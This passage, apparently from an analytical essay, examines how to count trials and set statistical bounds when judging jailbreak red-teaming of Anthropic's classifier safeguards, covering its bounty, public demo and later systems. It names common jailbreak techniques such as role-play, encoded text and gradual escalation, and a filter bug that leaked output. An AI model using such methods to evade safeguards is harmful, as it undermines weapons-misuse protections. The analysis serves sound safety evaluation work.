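Even with an exact count of transformations, the bound would be hard to interpret, because nobody has a complete list of jailbreak strategies from which to draw a random sample. Testers instead use the methods they already know, which are also the ones developers are most likely to have defended against.

Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by testing the filters on techniques held out of training. This is a better test of new attacks than reusing the training techniques, but the held-out set was not a random sample of unfamiliar strategies. The filter on the model's outputs did better on it than on the familiar techniques, and the paper suggests two reasons. The held-out techniques changed the model's inputs, so the outputs were not necessarily new to the filter. The set also contained more jailbreaks that made the model's answers worse,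 which may have made them look more suspicious. Sharma and colleagues also expect new strategies to appear as attackers improve their methods.

Testers can also change n by deciding what counts as a separate strategy. Suppose a tester tries 20 techniques and none of them works. Counting each technique once gives a bound of 13.9%. Combining the techniques in pairs adds 190 strategies and, if those also fail, lowers the bound to 1.4%. Adding every combination of three brings the total to 1,350 strategies and the bound to 0.22%. Sharma and colleagues recommend combining techniques because combinations are more likely to succeed. But all 1,350 strategies use the same 20 techniques, and a filter that recognises one technique will probably block most combinations containing it.

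The same question applies to STING's plans. The planner's instructions call for ten plans per task with different personas, contexts and approaches, so one could count 1,760 strategies over the 176 tasks. One could also count all the plans as a single strategy, hiding a harmful task behind a persona and a series of smaller requests. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.17% under the first count and 95% under the second.

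The number of prompts doesn't show how many strategies were tried either, because an automated system can send thousands of prompts that all use the same strategy. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) points out that an attack method tuned to produce one successful attack may never find a second, different one.

### Estimating the strategies that a test missed

One possible reply to these objections is that ecologists have no complete list of species either, yet they can use the species they find to estimate how much they have missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to find security flaws in software. He was responding to Hamlet and Taylor's argument that testers cannot state any degree of confidence that software has no flaws, however long a fuzzer runs without finding one.

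One of these methods is the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next draw is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

It works because a draw picked at random from the sample can be treated as if it were the newest. That draw would have been a discovery if no other draw shared its type, meaning the type appeared exactly once in the full sample. The share of such draws therefore estimates how often a new draw will be of a new type.

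Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 1,000 jailbreak attempts from its usage logs, all of them unsuccessful, and sorts them by strategy. If 12 strategies appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attempt uses an unseen strategy is 1.2%. The developer can make this estimate without a list of all possible strategies, but still has to decide where one strategy ends and another begins. Dividing strategies more finely will usually raise the estimate.

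Software testers also use the estimate when they have found no errors. In that case, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), it gives an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input exposes an error. An error would be a new type of behaviour, so its probability cannot exceed the combined probability of all unseen types. To use this argument for jailbreaks, the developer would have to define types so that a successful attack always counts as a new type.

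For the 1,000 logged attempts, this approach would put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The rule of three gives a tighter bound of 0.3% from the same sample, under the same assumption of independent draws. Good-Turing is therefore more useful for estimating how much of the attack traffic uses strategies that the sample missed.

The answer can be very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee based on work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N draws is within

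1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true value. For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this is about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee cannot rule out that 17% of attempts use unseen strategies. Getting the margin down to one percentage point would take about 257,000 draws. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of strategies, so the error will often be much smaller, but the developer can't know that without assuming something about the distribution.

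The guarantee also requires the draws to be independent and to come from a single distribution. Neither automated test meets this condition. STING's planner is told to make its plans different, so if each plan counts as a strategy, every strategy appears once and the estimated chance of a new one is 100%. In the Anthropic set, if every transformation appears with all ten questions, none appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. Both numbers result from how the researchers built the tests and don't measure what attackers will do.

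Böhme's experiments suggest that the method can tolerate some departure from independence. Many fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, as adaptive attackers do. He ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as it generated more inputs. But his central hypothesis is that rare discoveries explain what remains undiscovered within the fuzzer's search space, so a flaw that the fuzzer could never reach has no effect on the estimate. In jailbreak testing, a developer could run X-Teaming until it stopped finding anything new and still know nothing about the plans that STING would write.

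A random sample of real attack traffic would come closest to meeting the assumption, but attackers abandon methods that a filter blocks and copy ones that work, so last month's logs may be a poor guide to next month's attacks. The estimate also weights each strategy by how often people use it. A new method known to one skilled attacker might account for one attempt in a million, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it even if it succeeded every time.

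## Anthropic's bug bounty and public demo: counting attackers

Developers can also pay skilled people to look for unfamiliar attack methods. The attacker is then a natural unit of trial, because each person usually runs one campaign. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and asked experienced jailbreakers to apply. The bounty ran through HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with independent security testers.

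Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people. They chose nearly all the invitees by having another Claude model score applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. The attackers had about two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by prototype filters, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their submitted answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

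Of the 405, Sharma and colleagues count as active the 183 who sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the filters at least three times. The attackers submitted 113 reports and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| Unit of trial | n | Zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of effort | 4,720 (estimated) | 0.06% |
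| Query | at least 2,745 | at most 0.11% |
| Invited person | 405 | 0.74% |
| Active attacker | 183 | 1.6% |
| Report | 113 | 2.6% |

The number of queries is a minimum, calculated from the rule that each of the 183 active attackers had sent at least 15. The total was probably much higher, because they spent about 26 hours each on average. In any case, a single query is too small a trial for a universal jailbreak.

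Many of the queries were also weak tests. Sharma and colleagues sent a random 10% of them to a model trained to help with any request. Only about 16% produced an answer with at least half the expected detail, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. The rest would have counted as clean trials even if the system had no safeguards.

The bound per invited person is lower than the bound per active attacker only because it includes 222 people who did little or nothing. It is an upper bound on the chance that an invitation leads to a universal jailbreak, which is useful for planning another bounty but is little help in estimating how likely an active attacker is to succeed.

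Counting reports has the opposite problem. Attackers usually submit a report when they think they have found something, so a stronger safeguard should lead to fewer reports and therefore a higher bound. If the filters had been effective enough to reduce the number of reports to 20, the bound would have been 13.9%. The right n is also debatable. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28 reports from their analysis: 17 as not applicable, 9 for attacking the wrong domain and 2 because a resubmission had replaced them. The remaining 85 give a bound of 3.5%.

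The 1.6% bound per active attacker is therefore the most meaningful of the five. It applies to a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractically high.

### Which events had no failures

A language model graded each answer against a checklist of key facts from unrestricted answers. Sharma and colleagues report the results at two levels of detail. "Full detail" below means about as much detail as an unrestricted model gives.

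| Failure event | Times it happened |
|---|---|
| A report answers the easiest question in at least half detail | more than 30 |
| A report answers seven or more questions in at least half detail | 9 |
| A report answers the hardest question in at least half detail | 4 |
| A report answers all ten questions in at least half detail | 0 |
| A report answers six or more questions in full detail | 0 |
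| An attacker answers seven or more questions in full detail, across all their reports | 0 |

Attackers got an answer to every question at least four times, so the number of failures isn't zero when the unit is a single question. In the same random sample of queries, about 0.5% got a sufficiently detailed answer despite the filters.

The success rate also depends on the pass mark. If the organisers had required seven answers instead of ten, 9 of the 85 reports (10.6%) would have succeeded. The "vast majority" of queries in their general definition could mean seven, eight or nine out of ten.

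As in the automated test, the count of zero successes on all ten questions depends heavily on the hardest question. Only four reports contained an answer to it, so at most four could have contained answers to all ten. If an easier question had replaced it, the same attacks might have included a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious user would need answered.

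A tester also cannot count 85 reports on ten questions as 850 independent trials, because a report that answered one question was more likely to answer others. The easiest question had a success rate of about 36%. If every question had been that easy and successes had been independent, about three reports would have answered seven or more questions. Nine did, even though most questions were harder.

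The zeros at full detail are weaker evidence than they look because Anthropic paid for answers at half detail, which left attackers little reason to go further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

The result may also change if an attacker can combine several reports. The best attacker answered six questions in full detail this way. No single report answered all ten questions in at least half detail, but that doesn't rule out an attacker doing so across several reports. Sharma and colleagues base the assumptions in a simple model of how much the filters would hinder someone making a weapon on their best attacker, and use a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half detail. If those percentages correspond to six and four of the ten questions, that attacker answered all ten in at least half detail. However, Sharma and colleagues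 call the figures conservative, so they may have rounded up. The 1.6% bound therefore applies to an attacker who answers all ten questions in one report, and it may not hold for one who uses different methods for different questions.

Some of the successes may not have been very harmful. Attackers often reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or asked for long answers that were likely to match more of the checklist. On one question, a submission that never named the dangerous substance scored 8 points out of 12, compared with an average of 9.2 for an unrestricted model, yet Sharma and colleagues judged it less useful for causing harm than an unrestricted answer. The hardest question had only four successes, and a stricter judge might have found none.

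### The success that Anthropic set aside

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in how Anthropic had deployed the filters. Users could receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output filter had flagged harmful content. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a failure of the filters, because the output filter had detected the content.

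If it does count, the test has one failure, and the upper bound must allow for either no failures or one:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The first term is the probability that no attacker succeeds, and the second is the probability that exactly one does. For n = 183, the solution is 2.6%, up from 1.6% with no successes. When p is small, the bound is about 4.7/n, so one success raises it by more than half.

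A claim about the system as Anthropic had deployed it should count this report and use 2.6%, because the error would have helped an attacker. Leaving the report out is reasonable for a claim about the repaired system, since the repair could only make attacks harder. But the attacker who found the error may have stopped looking for other methods, which would make that person's trial incomplete. Removing that trial leaves 182 attackers, and the bound still rounds to 1.6%.

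Anthropic made this decision after seeing the report. A developer who can exclude successful jailbreaks after seeing them can report zero failures for many tests, so it helps to publish the excluded cases, as Sharma and colleagues did.

### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by filters for chemical weapons questions. The demo had eight questions, arranged as levels. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

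They judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last level and make substantial changes for some of the other levels. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. These two attackers used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

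The demo therefore had four failures, two or one, depending on which event counts as a failure. For a short time, it had one under the broadest definition and none under the narrowest. On 9 February, Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, posted that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025).

Stopping the demo early could have produced a bound below the success rate observed later. Anthropic later counted 339 participants. If all of them had already been active and the demo had ended after five days, the zero-failure bound for passing all eight levels would have been 0.88% per attacker. Two days later, the observed rate was 4 in 339, or 1.2%. These numbers can both be correct, because the first limits the chance of success within five days and the second measures success within seven. A tester who counts attackers therefore also needs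 to specify how long each one had.

Grading errors could also have affected the count. The automated grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had worked properly. Even this small share can matter when only a few people get close, because one wrong decision can change the number of successful attackers from zero to one. Two participants passed the seventh level but not the eighth, and Anthropic regraded their submissions before announcing the results.

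### Why all 339 participants passed the first level

In total, 13,960 people used Anthropic's demo. The announcement describes 339 people as attempting to jailbreak the system, but a footnote explains that Anthropic counted only participants who had passed at least one question. Anthropic's chart shows the same number passing the first level and four passing the last, so it doesn't show how many people tried the first level and failed.

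Choosing n this way makes the attackers look more successful, because it removes 13,621 people who failed at every level but keeps everyone who succeeded. With all 13,960 users in the denominator, the share who passed all eight levels falls from 1.2% to 0.03%.

The larger number is also flawed, because most users did not try very hard. The 339 had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, or roughly 11 hours each. All users together had more than 800,000 chats and spent over 10,000 hours. Subtracting the 339 from these totals suggests that the other 13,621 users averaged fewer than 40 chats and about half an hour each, and many were probably just curious.

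The bounty's activity rule is a better way to define an attacker because it selects people mainly by effort. Someone who sends 15 queries and gets blocked every time still counts. The rule would miss someone who found a universal jailbreak before the filters had blocked them three times, but this is unlikely. Anthropic could have applied the same rule to the demo, which would have made the two tests easier to compare.

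At most 85 people submitted the 85 reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed. If the bounty had counted only people with at least one passing answer in those reports, n would have been at most 85, and the zero-failure bound would have been at least about 3.5% instead of 1.6%.

### Comparing the demo with the bounty

The table below gives the demo's observed rates for its 339 participants, per participant, per chat and per hour. The last row gives the bounty's upper bounds.

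| Event | Successes | Per attacker | Per hour | Per chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all eight levels | 4 | 1.2% | 0.11% | 0.0013% |
| Universal or borderline jailbreak | 2 | 0.59% | 0.05% | 0.0007% |
| Universal jailbreak | 1 | 0.29% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| Bounty: all ten questions in one report | 0 | at most 1.6% | at most 0.06% | at most 0.11% per query |

All three of the demo's per-attacker rates are below the bounty's upper bound. If each of the bounty's 183 attackers had a 0.29% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there would be a 58% chance that none of them found one. At 1.2%, that chance would still be 11%. The bounty's lack of successes therefore doesn't show that its system was harder to break than the demo's.

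Comparing a rate from one test with an upper bound from the other is also misleading. The demo had one universal jailbreak among 339 attackers, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.4%. The bounty had no successes, but its upper bound is slightly higher, at 1.6%, because it had fewer attackers.

Counting hours leads to a different conclusion. At the demo's rate of four successes in 3,700 hours, the bounty's 4,720 hours would have produced about five successes, and the chance of none would have been 0.6%. That seems to be strong evidence that the bounty's system was more secure, but the evidence is weaker if the denominator is the 10,000 hours that all users spent on the demo, which raises the chance of none to about 15%.

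The 3,700 hours may not cover the whole demo. Leike had already posted totals of about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages on 9 February, and Anthropic's final announcement gives nearly the same figures. Either the totals were out of date by the end or the two counts included different people. Leike's post refers to messages and the announcement to chat interactions, so a "chat" in the table may be a single message rather than a whole conversation.

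The two systems and contests differed too much for us to tell from these calculations which system was safer. The bounty's filters covered four kinds of weapons and refused a large share of harmless requests. By the time of the demo, Anthropic had developed filters that refused far fewer. The demo had eight questions instead of ten, and its grader gave quick feedback, whereas bounty participants normally got one chance to revise a report.

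The incentives also differed. The bounty paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and $95,000 in total. The demo began without a prize. On its third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The successes came after Anthropic offered the prizes, but also after several days of practice, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

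Later descriptions can blur these differences. In its account of a newer version of the filters, Anthropic writes that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, so the newer account probably refers to the demo or to a later bounty. Anthropic (2025) ran another invitation-only programme that ended in May 2025, then moved its participants to a test of Claude Opus 4.

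The definition of the event has also changed. The August 2024 announcement required answers to a set number of harmful questions. Anthropic now describes a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets responses that violate its policies, "regardless of the input prompt". A method that works on any prompt is harder to find than one that works on ten questions, but a response can violate a policy without being detailed. Results from the two programmes should not be combined unless someone regrades them by the same standard.

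### Differences in skill and effort

The zero-failure formula assumes that every attacker has the same chance of success, which is clearly unrealistic. In another contest, studied in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025), 72 players, roughly a third of the total, solved all 11 challenges, while many others solved very few.

Unequal skill does not invalidate the 1.6% bound, provided that the claim is about the average attacker. Suppose that attacker i has a chance p_i of success. If the attackers work independently, the chance that all of them fail is

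(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

For a given average chance of success, this product is largest when all attackers have the same chance. A mixed group is therefore less likely to produce a clean result than a uniform one, so the formula for equal attackers gives a bound on the average chance that is, if anything, too high.

The bound is much weaker for the most skilled attackers. If a third of the bounty's attackers were experts, only 61 trials would bear directly on experts, and the bound for them would be 4.8%. If a tenth were experts, there would be about 18 such trials and the bound would be 15%. A safety claim about skilled attackers therefore requires knowing how many took part. Sharma and colleagues asked applicants whether they were newcomers, part-time hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, so they could calculate a separate bound for each group.

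Attackers also differ in effort, but someone who sent 15 queries and someone who worked on the problem for weeks each add one to n. If the attackers spent 4,720 hours altogether, at most 47 of them could have spent 100 hours or more, so the bound for an attacker who spends at least 100 hours is at least 6.2%, about four times the headline figure. A developer could replace this minimum with an exact bound by publishing how many attackers passed thresholds such as 10, 50 and 100 hours.

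Some evidence indicates that crowds of attackers differ less from one another than individual attackers do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which people tried to take control of AI agents through instructions hidden in material the agents read. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. But most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and attack success rates had no clear relationship with the exact number. This suggests that a developer can compare systems by giving each one a similar crowd, even though the result depends heavily on a small part of that crowd.

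### Shared methods and missing attackers

Attackers also have to be independent of one another. In the demo, the first participant to use a universal jailbreak was a team of two, and one of them later praised "collaborative efforts" in a comment to HackerOne. Counting a team as one attacker makes sense if its members work together throughout. Informal sharing is harder to handle, because a tip in a private chat doesn't appear in the organiser's records.

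If the bounty's 183 attackers had worked in groups of five whose members always succeeded or failed together, there would have been only about 37 independent trials, and the bound would have been 7.8%. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened. The bounty paid for individual reports and the demo's prizes went to whoever finished first, so participants had a financial reason to keep good methods to themselves.

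Attackers who never communicate can still try similar attacks. Sharma and colleagues surveyed the bounty's participants and found that common techniques included role-play, encoded text, conversations that became gradually more harmful, and well-known jailbreak templates. Some participants used other language models to help write their attacks. If many attackers start from the same public templates and use similar models, a filter that blocks one of them will tend to block the others. The 183 attackers may have tried far fewer than 183 different approaches.

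Participants in the prompt injection competition could also carry lessons between systems, seeing what worked on one model and adapting it for another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* warns that this may make attacks appear to transfer more easily. It also means that a developer who has the same 100 people attack two filters does not get 200 independent trials.

Bounty participants may differ from future attackers in ways that no correction for correlation can fix. They volunteered, and Anthropic selected them partly for good ethics, which malicious attackers presumably lack. A participant with a valuable method might also prefer to keep it secret, so a count of zero reports could miss a successful jailbreak. Anthropic could look for such cases in its usage logs, since participants had to use the system to test their methods.

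Other features of the tests made attacks easier than they would be in practice. A real attacker would not have a grader to confirm that an answer contained the right information, and might have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the week-long demo. In normal use, it could update them and investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. The true risk might be lower than the tests suggest because of these advantages, or higher because some attackers did not take part. Knowing the number of participants is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

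## Four classifier systems compared: counting queries or hours

After the public demo, Anthropic kept paying outside attackers to test newer versions of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these systems. It reports how many queries each one received and, for the newest, how many hours the attackers worked. It doesn't report how many people took part in any of the tests, so readers can't compute a bound per attacker.

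The oldest system uses one filter to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer. Attackers got past it by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. The exchange classifier therefore checks the answer together with the prompt. This takes more compute, so the two-stage system screens all traffic with a filter that needs little compute and sends only about 10% to a stronger one. The production system replaces the first filter with a probe, which checks the model's internal computations for signs of harmful content.

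In each test, attackers looked for one method that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To count, an answer needed at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, as in the 2024 bounty. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight. The last column below counts attacks that got answers to all eight.

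| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for that rate | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 | 0 |

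### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues use the rate per thousand queries as their main measure because the systems received unequal amounts of red teaming. The raw counts would exaggerate the improvement. The production system had one-thirteenth as many vulnerabilities as the oldest one, but it received less than a third as many queries, so the rate per query fell by a factor of about 3.7.

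Dividing by queries corrects for unequal effort only if a query takes the same effort in every test. Suppose the attackers on one system used a script to send each prompt five times. They might find a few more vulnerabilities, but they would send five times as many queries, so the reported rate would probably fall even though the filters were the same.

Anthropic changed the programme in ways that could have had a similar effect. For the two newest systems, it gave attackers free access instead of API credits that ran out as they sent queries. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so someone whose method answered six of the eight questions had less reason to report it. But it probably made attacks easier by giving participants practice questions with the marking criteria. It also replaced four of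 the eight target questions. Comparing the two older systems with the two newer ones therefore mixes the effects of changes to the filters with those of changes to the test.

The query totals also depend on which users Anthropic counted. To exclude people using the programme for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. But the filters being tested determine which queries are refused. A skilled attacker who learned to avoid refusals could fall below 5% and be left out of the total, while a stricter filter could push some casual users above it.

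### How much one vulnerability can show

Anthropic describes the production system as having the lowest successful attack rate of any approach it has tested. This is true of the observed rates, but a single vulnerability is too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% interval for the production system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, a more than 200-fold range that includes the oldest system's observed rate of 0.0187.

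If the production system had been as vulnerable as the oldest system's observed rate suggests, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. A test twice as long with the same success rate would have been more convincing. Two vulnerabilities in 396,000 queries would give an upper limit of 0.0182 per thousand queries, just below the oldest system's observed rate, which is itself uncertain.

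The evidence for some improvement is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems and 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time.

These calculations assume that the vulnerabilities were discovered independently. But one person who finds a weakness may submit several variations on it, so the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system could have come from 13 people or from 3. If they came from 3, the intervals should be wider, as they should be when several responses come from one prompt.

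### From queries to hours

Testing found no universal jailbreaks in the production system, so the zero-failure formula applies to that kind of failure. Counting each of the 198,000 queries as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.0015% per query. But a single query is too small to be a trial, as it was in the bounty.

Hours are closer to what people mean by effort. They need a slightly different formula because time is continuous and has no natural unit to count. Suppose that universal jailbreaks occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and divide each hour into m short slices, each with a λ/m chance of success. The probability of no success in T hours is then

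(1 − λ/m)^(mT)

As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT), the probability of zero events in a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare events over time). Setting it equal to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so the upper bound on λ is about 3/T. The rule of three therefore works for hours too, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the tester measures time in hours or minutes.

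Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, which gives an upper bound of 0.17% per hour. The chance of finding a universal jailbreak within h hours is 1 − e^(−λh), so the same result also gives bounds for longer efforts:

| Unit | Amount in the test | Upper bound on the chance of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 198,000 | 0.0015% |
| Hour | 1,736 | 0.17% |
| 30-hour effort | about 58 | 5% |
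| 100-hour effort | about 17 | 16% |

It took 30 hours to find the production system's one high-risk vulnerability and 100 hours to find the exchange classifier's one universal jailbreak. The last two rows are therefore the most relevant for a developer worried about attackers this persistent. A 16% chance of success is much higher than "198,000 attempts" suggests.

### When attackers learn

The last two rows also depend on the assumption that the rate is constant. If it is, an attacker's hundredth hour is as likely to produce a jailbreak as the first, and 100 people working for one hour each are as likely to succeed as one person working for 100 hours. Real attackers spend their early hours learning how the filters respond, so their hourly chance of success probably rises at first. It may fall later as they run out of ideas.

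Suppose that 58 attackers each spent 30 hours on the production system. The total would be close to 1,736 hours, but the test would provide no information about what happens after hour 30. If every universal jailbreak took at least 40 hours to develop, this test would find none, however many people took part. If 17 attackers each spent 100 hours instead, the total would be about the same, but the test would include 17 trials of a 100-hour effort.

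If an attacker's hourly chance of success grows in proportion to the time already spent, the chance accumulated over h hours grows with h². The 58 attackers would still give an upper bound of 5% for a 30-hour effort, but the bound for a 100-hour effort would be 44%, compared with 16% with a constant rate.

Learning also affects comparisons between systems. If attackers need a long time to get started, a test that ends early will have a low rate per query or per hour even if the filters are weak. The production system received the fewest queries of the four and had the lowest rate. As with the bounty, readers could check for this effect if they knew how many hours each participant spent.

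### How to estimate hours

The 1,736 hours is an estimate, because nobody timed the attackers. Cunningham and colleagues adapted a method that Sharma and colleagues had developed for the 2024 bounty. It divides time into short intervals, counts those in which an attacker sent at least one query, and multiplies the count by the interval's length. Cunningham and colleagues used five-minute intervals, so 1,736 hours corresponds to about 20,800 active intervals. An attacker who sends a query, thinks for 20 minutes and sends another adds only ten minutes to the total.

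For the 2024 bounty, Sharma and colleagues chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 attackers reported in a survey. They warn that people may have overstated their hours. Their 90% interval for total hours ran from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the central estimate. If the production estimate is equally uncertain, the bound could range from 0.11% to 0.25% per hour.

A script left running overnight also inflates the count of hours by adding time when nobody is working. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by excluding queries sent through the API at more than 1.5 times the fastest manual rate, and their estimate changed by less than 150 hours. The production test averaged about 114 queries per active hour, or one every 32 seconds, so scripts may well have sent some of those queries.

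### Time to discovery

Testers can also measure how long successful attackers took. For the oldest system, the four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours, according to the people who found them. The exchange classifier's single universal jailbreak took 100 hours. For the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues report an average of 33 hours for high-risk vulnerabilities. This was shorter than the exchange classifier's 100 hours, although the two systems had almost the same number of vulnerabilities per query.

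These times are very different from the total effort per discovery. The production system's only discovered vulnerability took its finder 30 hours, but all the attackers together spent 1,736 hours. The average discovery time leaves out everyone who failed. Survival analysis, which Talokar and colleagues applied to automated attacks, would include the unsuccessful attackers as censored observations, but it requires a record of how long each person tried.

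Cunningham and colleagues also compare the shortest discovery time for each system, and the production system's 30 hours is the longest of the four. But when a system has only one vulnerability, its shortest time is the time for that vulnerability. The oldest system had 13 discovery times, any of which could have been short. If discovery times follow the constant-rate model, the shortest of 13 is on average a thirteenth of the average for a single one. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that measures other than the rate per query probably depend much more on the amount of red teaming.

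### What counted as universal

The count of zero universal jailbreaks depends on a threshold that Cunningham and colleagues word in several ways. For the production system, they report that no attack answered all eight questions in at least half detail. For the two-stage system, they report that no attack answered all eight "at a level of detail similar to a model without safeguards". An attack that answered all eight in half detail could have fallen short of this higher standard.

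In a footnote, they instead define universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on "a majority of target queries", whereas the original 2025 definition required the "vast majority". Five out of eight is a majority, so under this definition every high-risk vulnerability would count as universal. The production system would then have one universal jailbreak instead of none, and its upper bound would rise from 0.0015% to 0.0024% per query and from 0.17% to 0.27% per hour.

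### The two-stage system and outside experts

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Counting queries would still make the evidence for this system look stronger than the evidence for the production system. If none of the attacks in its 569,000 queries met the all-eight threshold, the upper bound is 0.0005% per query, about a third of the production system's bound.

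The bound applies to queries like those that bounty participants sent, so the experts' success doesn't contradict it. Even if each query had only a 0.0005% chance of success, someone who sent 100,000 independent queries would have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. The experts also had more skill and better tools than the typical participant, and we can't infer what such people would achieve from ordinary queries, however many there are.

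In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur argues that we can interpret a test without failures only if we know how often the same procedure succeeds against a system known to be vulnerable. The oldest system provides that reference, since bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to it. At that rate per query, they would have found an average of 3.3 in the two-stage system and 1.1 in the production system. The chance of finding none would have been 4% for the two-stage system and 32% for the production system.

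Kaur uses these chances to measure the evidence, dividing the probability of a clean result from an unsafe system by its probability from a safe one. If an unsafe system is as vulnerable as the oldest system, and bounty participants would never break a safe one, the clean result multiplies the odds that the system is safe by about 26 for the two-stage system but only about 3 for the production system. The evidence is stronger for the two-stage system even though outside experts broke it, because "safe" here means safe from bounty participants.

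Cunningham and colleagues report no expert success against the production system. They thank three outside organisations for red-teaming "various versions" of their system: the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), its US counterpart CAISI, and the research organisation FAR.AI. But they don't specify which versions each one tested, so the experts may have failed to break the production system or may not have tried.

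The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later reported that an automated attack had succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Human red-teamers had fully succeeded only once in thousands of hours.

### When every system fails

For expert testers, time to discovery can be more useful than a count of successes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so the zero-failure bound never applies to these results. The share of systems broken is always 100% and can't show whether safeguards are improving, but the time needed to break them can. For requests about biological misuse, the Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes an improvement of this size as going from 10 minutes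 to 7 hours.

A ratio this large is some evidence that the newer system is harder to break, even if each time comes from only one discovery. Under the constant-rate model, if the two systems were equally hard to break, the newer one would take at least 40 times as long by chance only about 1 time in 41. The comparison is fair only if equally skilled testers worked on both systems, and testers who had already broken one would bring that experience to the next.

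The time also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies, who works at the Institute, reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A bound per hour for weapons questions therefore can't be applied to other subjects. In the Institute's later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the version before the update.

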